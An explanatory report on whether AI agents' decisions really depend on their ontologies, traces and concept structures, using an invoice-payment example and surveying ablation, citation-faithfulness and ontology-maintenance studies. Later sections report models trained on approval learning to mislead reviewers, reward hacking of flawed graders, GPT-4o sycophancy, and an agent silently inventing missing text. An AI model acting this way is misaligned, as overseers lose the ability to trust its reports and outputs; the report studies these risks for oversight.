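The way reasoning is displayed can also affect how well people check it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems. Those who read plain text detected 73.5% of the errors, and those who used an interactive graph of the steps detected 85.6%. The graph users also found the exact faulty step more often (85.2% against 66.1%) and took about seven seconds less per problem.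 Text with coloured highlights and buttons for moving between steps reached 80.6% detection, so more than half of the improvement didn't require a graph.

The problems came from a pool in which 450 of 500 solutions contained a planted error, so the experiment is a poor guide to false alarms. The errors were also in the displayed steps, and people could compare those steps with the original problem beside them. The apartment formula had no such faulty step, and people had to notice something about the apartment itself. The line about framework agreements falls somewhere between the two, because it is on the screen but nothing beside it shows that it is wrong.

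### Removing a link and rerunning 100 invoices

The company can measure how often decisions depend on a line by removing it and rerunning many invoices instead of one. Suppose it takes 100 invoices that the agent has paid, copies them into a test system, and removes the link that makes framework agreements a kind of contract. A program that applies the remaining rules finds that 40 of the payments are no longer authorized. The agent had cited the removed link in its trace for all 40. The other 60 invoices fall under ordinary contracts, so the agent should still pay them.

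The agent then processes all 100 invoices again. It withholds 28 of the 40 payments, so the measured dependence on the link is 70%. It still makes the other 12, so those decisions did not rest on the link that their trace cites. The agent may have learned in training that a framework agreement is a contract, or it may pay anything that looks like a normal invoice. Either way, correcting the line would not stop these payments.

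An overall score would hide much of this. The agent made the right decision on 88 of the 100 invoices, but an agent that ignored the ontology would still get 60 right. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) tested a model at several points in its training on edited puzzles about links in a graph. The model's accuracy rose from 79% to 97% on edits that left the answer unchanged, but fell from 63% to 21% on edits that changed it. The model may have ignored the edits or found the changed puzzles harder. Either way, the company should repeat its test whenever it changes the model.

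It also needs a second run with the ontology unchanged, because agents don't always decide the same way twice. If 2 of the 40 payments stop in that run too, the estimate becomes:

dependence = 28/40 − 2/40 = 65%

Even without that correction, 40 decisions give only a rough estimate. If 28 of them change, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

Removing the rule is a mild edit, because ontology languages treat missing facts as unknown and an agent might reasonably fill the gap with its general knowledge of contracts. The company could also add the opposite rule, that no framework agreement authorises a payment. An agent that still paid would then be contradicting the ontology. In *NoisyCausal*, missing links affected answers less than false ones did, which suggests that the two edits would give different figures.

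The same method can show which part of a long trace matters. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes individual concepts, links or whole paths from the facts a model has received to see which influence the answer. If a trace cites five lines, testing each one on 100 invoices takes 500 runs, plus 100 for the unedited comparison. The program that works out the correct decisions has to account for overlaps, because if two lines each authorise a payment, removing only one should not change the decision.

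### Classifiers that depend on their concepts by design

Some image classifiers are designed so that their answers depend on readable concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, a term from 2020, one part turns a picture into a list of these concepts, and another part classifies the picture from that list. A person can correct a concept, and the model will recalculate its answer. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a detector reports dots on unmarked skin, and the user sets "dots" to absent.

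Corrections usually help. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthened the concepts that the dataset's labels marked as present in each picture:

| Pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| CUB (bird species) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 60.67% | 9.92% |

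The model clearly used its concepts, since accuracy on birds fell to 53.54% in a control where the changes did not match the named concepts. But corrections that gave the model true information about a picture also turned some right answers wrong. On birds, this happened roughly once for every two wrong answers the corrections fixed. A manager who corrects a true-or-false line in an ontology should therefore also check decisions that were right before.

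In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the classifier reads only a written caption. Adding one concept raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on pictures from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. But the researchers chose the concept from the correct class, and a person who knew which concept to add would often already know the answer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that accuracy rose steadily as more groups of concepts were corrected, but it too simulated the corrections from the dataset's labels.

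These figures therefore show what happens when every correction is right. In practice, people would get some corrections wrong and have time to make only a few. *Measuring What Matters* points out that the value of a correction depends on which concepts and cases people are asked to look at.

Even a design like this doesn't guarantee that a model's decisions depend on its concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes models that bypass their concepts, because the concept scores can carry other information about the picture. Such models respond less when someone corrects a concept or deliberately enters a wrong one. An agent can bypass its ontology in far more ways than these classifiers can bypass their concepts. It can also use the invoice, the supplier's e-mails and whatever it learned in training, and usually nothing forces it to decide from the ontology alone.

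### What happens when people edit a language model's structure

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Twelve open models wrote a structure, such as a marking rubric, before giving an answer. In each task, a fixed calculation determines the answer from the structure, so the researchers could edit the structure and know exactly what the new answer should be. In the chemistry task, for instance, they changed some rubric entries from true to false, which changed the score the student should receive.

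The averages over the twelve models are as follows:

| Task | Structure | Answer matched it before the edit | Answer matched it before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Rubric | 63% | 46% |
| Checking factual claims | Answers to smaller questions | 70% | 46% |
| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 29% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each step | 46% | 23% |

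Looking only at the unedited cases would overstate how much the answers depend on the structures. The problem was worst where a model could find the answer another way, such as by working out a program's output from the program itself. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, could do this. Its answers matched its own record of the program's steps 74% of the time, but matched both before and after an edit only 16% of the time. In chemistry grading, where the score has to come from the rubric, larger models generally did better.

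This matters for the invoice agent because a capable model has already learned its own way to handle an invoice. A better model could therefore depend less on the ontology, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

The models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error. This is a problem for overseers, who mostly correct errors. The choice of cases may explain part of the difference, since the corrections all involved cases the model had already gotten wrong, which were probably harder.

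Telling the models to trust the edited structure did not reliably help. With the strongest instructions, one model's score on the combined before-and-after measure rose from 52% to 63% in chemistry but fell from 31% to 21% on factual claims. Training it to follow edits raised the chemistry score to 73% but hardly changed the result for factual claims. The best remedy was to have the models pass the structure to a program that calculated the answer, which shrank the gap to less than three percentage points in most cases. That is an easier task, as the model only has to copy the edited structure correctly, but it may be exactly what a company needs.

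Somov and colleagues conclude that the structures influence the answers but don't reliably determine them. They turned off reasoning mode in the models that had it, and the models wrote their own structures for each case. Current models with an approved company ontology might do better.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contains a more extreme case. The researchers redefined the arithmetic operators in school maths problems so that ordinary arithmetic would give the wrong result. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote a graph of calculations for each problem and also stated an answer. When software executed the graphs, 44.29% gave the right answer. Only 0.20% of the model's stated answers were right, while 42.0% matched the results of ordinary arithmetic. Someone checking the graph would often have approved a correct calculation that the model's stated answer was not based on.

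#### Replacing the whole graph

Canedo's study used newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a larger change. It replaced all the facts for a question with facts from an unrelated question:

| Instruction to the model | Score with the right facts | Score with unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Use only these facts | 0.579 | 0.005 |
| Use these facts and your own knowledge | 0.627 | 0.231 |

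These answers depended heavily on the graph. With the stricter instruction, the score fell almost to zero after the swap. With the looser one, the remaining score came from the models' memory, since it was 0.551 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the others. The instruction to use only the supplied facts seems to have worked much better here than similar instructions did for Somov and colleagues. One likely reason is that unrelated facts contain no plausible answer, whereas a model given a slightly edited rubric can still see the student's work. The invoice company's corrections are more like the edited rubric than the unrelated facts.

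The models also didn't signal that the facts they were given were wrong. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal that an agent has stopped using its graph. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing the graph barely changed accuracy, as measured by the wording of the answers, but eliminated all traceable evidence.

### Traces as evidence

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. In its example, a model names the capital of Germany from memory, then finds and cites a document that supports the answer. The citation is correct, but it isn't faithful because the answer didn't come from the document.

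In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citations can be changed. The model answered questions from five numbered passages and cited one for each sentence. When asked who played the Joker in a Batman film, it named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then copied four words of this answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

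The untrained baseline model moved its citation to the altered passage in 9% to 15% of cases across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 3% of cases on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. All of these models are small. The test also measures how often planted words can cause a model to cite a passage, which isn't quite the same as how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. But it shows that some citations depend on matching words. At the invoice company, a trace might cite the line about framework agreements simply because the invoice contains the words "framework agreement".

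The study also shows why the unedited comparison run matters. In one version, the researchers planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage every time without the planted words, and somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time with them. Without the comparison run, the 79% to 90% rate would look like strong evidence that the planted words worked.

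Software can at least check that the cited lines exist. In Canedo's study, even when the graph was right, only about 91% of the facts that models cited matched facts they had received. A company should automatically reject a trace that cites a line missing from its ontology. A trace that passes this check may still be unfaithful.

Someone who wants to contest a decision also needs more than a list of lines. *Responsible generation and evaluation of agentic AI* (2026) proposes a standard evidence file for each run of an agent, so that a person who wasn't there can reconstruct what the agent did, what evidence it used, which controls were active and where people intervened. The proposal scores the completeness of this evidence separately from whether the decision was correct. This is sensible because the payment to Harrow Cleaning could have a complete file and still be wrong. The proposal's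 developers demonstrated the design in three scenarios, but how much it helps reviewers is unknown.

### When dependence is only partial

People who favour readable structures can accept these results and still argue that partial dependence is useful if somebody measures it. In the invoice test, correcting one line stopped 28 payments that the company would otherwise have had to find one at a time. The other 12 are a problem mainly if the company believes it has stopped all 40.

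Some concept models openly allow for partial dependence. They have a side channel, which carries information that the concepts leave out. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) measures how often such a model gives the same prediction when it uses only the concepts. The paper also shows how to calculate how many cases the measurement needs. If n is the number of independent cases, the chance that the measured share is off by ε or more is at most

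2e^(−2nε²)

A share measured on 100 cases is within about 14 percentage points of the true share, with 95% confidence. Getting within 5 points takes about 740 cases, which a company with thousands of past invoices can easily supply.

The invoice company could compare the agent's decisions with those of a program that applies only the approved rules. This comparison can't replace the removal test, because before anyone removed the link, the agent's and the program's decisions matched on all 40 payments, including the 12 that didn't depend on the link. But once the manager has corrected the line, the decisions will differ on those 12, and the company can hold them for a person to review. The comparison works best when the rules are simple and the necessary facts are on record. Tuan and Sanyal warn that translating an agent's free text into formal statements introduces new errors. A program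 with an incomplete ontology would also hold many legitimate payments.

How closely the agent's decisions must depend on the structure varies with what the company wants to use it for. To settle a dispute about a past payment, it may be enough that the approved lines and the recorded facts support the decision, whatever led the agent to it. The argument for justification is most convincing in this case. To predict what the agent will do next month, or to change it by editing a line, the company needs the decisions to depend on that line. If the manager sees "70%" beside the line about framework agreements, they know that correcting the line will not be enough and that a program or a person has to stop the remaining payments.

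## Keeping a validated structure correct

Suppose the purchasing manager has now noticed and corrected the line about framework agreements. In two years, someone may need to know who corrected it, on what evidence, and whether the correction still holds, and the manager may have left by then. The company therefore has to record more than the line itself, and it needs a rule for when an expert must review the line again.

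### A card for one rule

Liliana Ferreira, of the Portuguese firm Mondegreen.ai, proposes a format for such records in *Knowledge Cards*. Each card covers one narrow topic, such as a machine fault or a compliance rule. It takes its terms from a formal ontology and counts as a draft until an expert signs it. In Ferreira's main example, a wind-farm agent uses a card to diagnose a damaged gearbox bearing from vibration and metal particles in the oil. If someone greased the bearing in the previous 48 hours, the vibration reading is unreliable, so the card no longer applies and the agent must ask a person.

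A card for the invoice company might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | Payment of an invoice that cites a framework agreement |
| Entities | Invoice, framework agreement, separate order |
| Relationships | The agreement fixes prices for the order. The order authorises payment of the invoice. |
| Reasoning in words | A framework agreement only fixes prices. Pay only if an order covers the work. |
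| Reasoning as a formal rule | If an invoice cites a framework agreement and an order covers the invoice, the order authorises payment |
| Card lapses if | The agreement commits the company to a minimum purchase |
| A person decides if | The supplier reports an order by phone that is not on record |
| Sources | The manager's statement; an e-mail refusing an earlier invoice; the text of agreement 12 |
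| Signed by | The purchasing manager, with name and date |
| Version | 2.0, checked against version 5 of the ontology. Replaces 1.0, which required no order. |

Version 1.0 stays on file, so an auditor can compare last year's payments with the rule that applied then.

The plain-language sentence forbids payment without an order, but the formal rule only permits payment with one. In the rule language of Ferreira's example, a new rule can add conclusions but can't cancel old ones. If the ontology still treats framework agreements as contracts that authorise payment, software can still reach the old conclusion. The manager has to correct the ontology too, and someone then has to recheck every card that uses the changed term. The ontology version on each card shows whether it needs rechecking.

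Ferreira also shows that a lapse condition overrides any amount of evidence for the card's conclusion. This follows from how the format defines the condition, so it is not a finding about how agents behave. An agent that reads the card as ordinary text could still ignore the condition, and the override applies only to conditions that someone has written down.

The format is still a proposal. Ferreira has built prototype cards for energy and pharmaceuticals and published a draft specification, but reports no test of whether agents follow the cards or whether the cards help experts find more errors. The sample card is signed "reliability-engineer-anon", presumably for privacy, though a real card would need a name.

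The sources on a card can also be false. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 37 Gene Ontology curators practised working with agents. In one exercise, the agent had to copy the abstracts of listed papers into a table. Its connection to the database of papers sometimes failed. The agent then switched to another service that returned incomplete text, and it invented plausible text to fill the gaps without telling anyone. Many participants noticed, and the organisers later found the cause in the agent's logs. They recommend giving agents lookup tools and checking the output with software, a step they had left out of the workshop for simplicity.

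Software developers already have a suitable tool for sign-off, the pull request, which keeps a proposed edit separate until someone approves it. *The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2025) describes an agent that drafts changes to an ontology of cell types as pull requests. A human curator reviews each one, and 73 had entered the ontology by the time of the paper. That number includes only accepted changes, so it doesn't show how many errors the curators caught.

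### When to review a rule again

Genetics has working rules for rechecking validated knowledge, because new findings keep changing the evidence that a gene causes a disease. ClinGen, a project that grades this evidence, bases the timing of each recheck on how strong the evidence is. In *ClinGen Hereditary Cardiovascular Disease Gene Curation Expert Panel*, 29 specialists reviewed genes linked to a thickening of the heart muscle. They rechecked links with moderate evidence after two years and disputed or weakly supported links after three. They reopened definitive and refuted links only if new or contradictory evidence had appeared. *Generating Clinical-Grade Gene–Disease Validity Classifications Through the ClinGen Data Platforms* explains that such a schedule is needed because researchers discover around 200 new disease genes a year.

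Laboratories that test for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer also use events to prompt reviews. The *EMQN best practice guidelines for genetic testing* require a laboratory to consider a new review once a set period has passed and something relevant happens, such as finding the same genetic variant in another patient or a doctor asking before an operation. If the new classification would change treatment, the laboratory should notify other laboratories and the professionals concerned.

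The invoice company could review its card every year, and whenever the purchasing policy changes, a supplier disputes a refusal, or the signatory leaves. Exempting lines that seem settled would be risky. "Every framework agreement is a contract" looked settled from the start, and evidence against it would appear only if somebody happened to question one of the wrong payments it caused.

Someone also has to be responsible for the review. *Genetic testing and counseling for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy* reports that geneticists have not settled whether the laboratory, the doctor who ordered the test or the family is responsible. A signature shows who approved a line but not who must check it next, so the company should assign the card to a job role as well as a person.

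### Errors in a vocabulary that experts maintain

Errors last for years even with careful maintenance. SNOMED CT, the vocabulary for medical records, has professional editors and regular releases. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how its remaining errors affect searches for patients. They used the records of about 7 million Americans and 455 errors that experts had confirmed, of which 407 were missing links and 48 were wrong links.

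A search for a condition returns every patient with that condition or with anything below it in the hierarchy. One missing link can therefore hide a whole group of patients, and one wrong link can add a group that doesn't belong:

| Faulty link | Patients found | Patients found after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing: knee osteoarthritis is a kind of knee arthritis | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Missing: spondylosis is a kind of arthritis of the spine | 197,609 | 945,118 |
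| Missing: infected traumatic blister of the trunk is a kind of traumatic blister | 29,808 | 29,885 |
| Wrong: metabolic encephalopathy is a kind of toxic metabolic encephalopathy | 192,904 | 68,056 |
| Wrong: closed head injury is a kind of closed head wound | 201,061 | 193,926 |

A researcher who searched for knee arthritis would have found 7% of the patients they should have. Searches for broader concepts missed a smaller share, because those concepts include many of the same patients through other links. Searches for knee arthritis and every concept above it found an average of 87% of the patients they should have.

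Hao and colleagues report that both kinds of error significantly reduced accuracy. But a missing link can never help a search find more of the right patients, so the statistical test was almost certain to give this result. The sizes of the effects are more informative, and they vary greatly. For 16 of the 48 wrong links, the records contained no patients with either condition. Hao and colleagues suggest that editors repair the links with the largest effects first. The invoice company could also prioritize its repairs, by counting how many payments depend on each line.

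The missing links came from a pool of 812 that experts had confirmed in six earlier studies. By the September 2023 release, the editors had fixed 368 of them, or 45%. There are probably many more errors that no expert has confirmed. One of the six studies used software to find 3,228 possible missing links, and an expert who checked 100 of them agreed that 89 were missing. At that rate, nearly 2,900 of the 3,228 were missing.

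Software can suggest repairs too, but high confidence may not mean a repair is correct. In *Ontology Refinement with Embeddings and LLMs*, two experts accepted all six high-confidence repairs from the best version of the metal-casting system, but both rejected 10 of the 16 from the version that used GPT-4o mini.

*A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* (Lee, Minshall and Lau, 2026) provides a common way to classify such errors. Its criteria are whether each part of the vocabulary is clear, concise, consistent, correct, complete, current and in line with the editorial rules, and whether the vocabulary as a whole covers its field. It also separates errors of commission, where something is included that shouldn't be, from errors of omission.

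Omissions need separate attention because the vocabulary's records cover only what editors withdraw, not what they never added. By December 2025, editors had withdrawn 38,888 concepts as duplicates, 32,800 as ambiguous and 9,041 as outdated. But they record no reason when they withdraw a link between concepts. The records therefore can't show how often errors like the one about knee arthritis occur.

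Lee tried the framework on 58 concepts for CT scans in the Canadian edition and found at least one potential problem in 38. This was one specialist's judgement on one small area, and nobody outside the team has yet tested the framework on a large project.

### Learning from corrections

An expert's correction can also improve the next draft. Some biology databases already work this way. *Engaging the scientific community in high-quality biocuration* (2026) describes LitSuggest, a program that recommends papers to curators and keeps learning from their feedback.

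The simplest method is to put corrected items in the drafting model's prompt as examples. Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials*, asked six models to turn passages about radiation damage into small knowledge graphs. They counted a graph as a success if matching the experts' version took at most about a tenth of the maximum possible editing. Without examples, the best combination of model and prompt succeeded on 15.3% of 111 passages. With 15 hand-prepared examples, the best combination succeeded on 45.9%.

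The first figure is even worse than it looks, because fourteen of the passages were irrelevant and a model that returned nothing every time could have scored 12.6%. The second may overstate performance on new material, because the examples came from the same five articles as the test. The experts also made the answer key by correcting a model's drafts, and that model had also been given examples. Still, 15 examples take little work to prepare, and Sbodio and colleagues had too few to train a model on. The reviewers' work also showed that the ontology couldn't express what they needed without ambiguity. No example could fix that, so the team changed the ontology.

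The model may copy mistakes in the examples. If the examples include the manager's corrected line, the model may also apply it too widely and treat no agreement as authorising payment.

A correction can instead become a test that every new draft must pass. For example, an invoice that cites agreement 12 and has no order should be held. A drafting agent that sees this test could pass it by adding an exception for agreement 12 alone, so the company should keep similar cases hidden from the agent. Tests also go out of date. If the company starts paying a fixed monthly fee under some agreements, a correct new rule may fail an old test.

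If the company collected enough corrections, it could train the model on them. *Thomson* (2026) describes how to make training data automatically from knowledge graphs. The items that a graph links to a question serve as right answers, and other items of the same type serve as wrong ones, though the paper notes that they are wrong only "up to extraction error". If someone used SNOMED CT this way, the missing link would teach a model that osteoarthritis of the knee is not a kind of knee arthritis. To correct an error like that, the company would have to retrain the model, whereas it can delete a bad example from a prompt in a minute.

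### Rewarding a model for approval

The drafting model could also learn from the experts' verdicts alone, with a reward for each line they approve. It might then learn to write true lines, or just lines that reviewers accept, whether or not they are true.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on reading questions and programming problems. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly. As is usual, an automatic grader rated the output during training in place of people. Wen and colleagues then had 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judge answers the model gave before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

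| Task | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, grader trained for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general-purpose grader | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. Reviewers caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% after. At those rates, they would accept 96 of the 200 errors in a 1,000-line draft instead of 59. The grader for programs had rewarded any program that passed two simple tests. After training, some wrong programs passed every test the reviewers wrote, and the code was harder to read.

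Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised serious criticisms of this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The grader never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

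This flaw makes the experiment a poor guide to ordinary training, but it resembles the invoice company's situation. The drafting model can't learn the unwritten rule about separate orders by reading, just as Wen's model couldn't learn the end of a story. The purchasing manager's verdicts on the draft can supply the missing rule, but if someone from another department reviews it, the model will be rewarded for lines that sound right to that person.

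Newer experiments suggest when a model will exploit a grader's weakness. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a small model learned to exploit a flawed grader only on hard maths problems, where honest success was presumably rare. Whether it learned a trick depended on both how often the grader accepted the trick and how often the model tried it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models exploited some planted biases but not others, perhaps because they rarely produced the behaviour the grader favoured. The framework agreement has all these risk factors: the right answer is hard to find, models readily produce the wrong one, and most reviewers would accept it.

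The graders in both studies were models, not people, and none of these experiments trained a model to draft ontologies. Such training also normally uses far more than the few hundred verdicts a company would have. But a weaker form of the problem can occur without training. If the company tries ten drafting prompts and keeps the one whose drafts get the most approvals, it may be choosing the most persuasive prompt.

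Something similar happened in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became so eager to please that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but that it released the update anyway because users in trials liked the model. The update combined several changes, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

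The invoice company could watch for this by planting the same kinds of error in each new draft. If reviewers approve more often but catch a smaller share of the planted errors, the drafts are becoming convincing faster than they are becoming correct.

### When experts disagree

Some corrections would only replace one expert's view with another's. Lee and colleagues had a mild disagreement of this kind when they classified ten problems from the Canadian audit, and at first all three agreed on only six. In one dispute, they variously called the same fault incorrect, inconsistent and a breach of the editorial rules. They chose the last because the rules covered exactly this case. A written rule can quickly settle how to record something, but it can't settle whether the legal or the purchasing department is right about framework agreements.

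The company could keep both views. Europeana, which combines the catalogues of European museums, libraries and archives, lets each institution keep its own description of an object. *Preserving contextual information in cultural heritage metadata through multidimensional knowledge graphs* (2026) points out that this works only for whole records, not for single statements.

*Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) instead attributes each claim to whoever made it. "According to Archbishop Ussher, the Earth was created in 4004 BC" is a true statement about Ussher, although the date is wrong. Software can then check whether two people's claims could both be true. At the invoice company, "a framework agreement is a contract" and "a framework agreement authorises no payment" conflict only if every contract authorises payment. If the lawyers never believed that, both departments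 can keep their statements.

Where the disagreement is real, *A Conceptual Model for Attributions in Event-Centric Knowledge Graphs* (2025) proposes combining viewpoints only where they agree sufficiently. That suits a researcher who wants to compare views, but an agent has to either pay the invoice or hold it. For document labelling, *Assessing Semantic Annotation Activities with Formal Concept Analysis* (2025) allows experts to build different ontologies for the same material but requires one agreed version for each activity. The legal department could therefore keep its own definition for disputes with suppliers, while the payment agent uses the purchasing department's.

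Someone still has to choose the version for each activity, and it should probably be whoever is accountable for the result. For payments, this might be the finance director. The card would then record the director's name and the objection from the department whose version was not chosen. Until the director decides, the agent should hold the invoices that the two versions treat differently.
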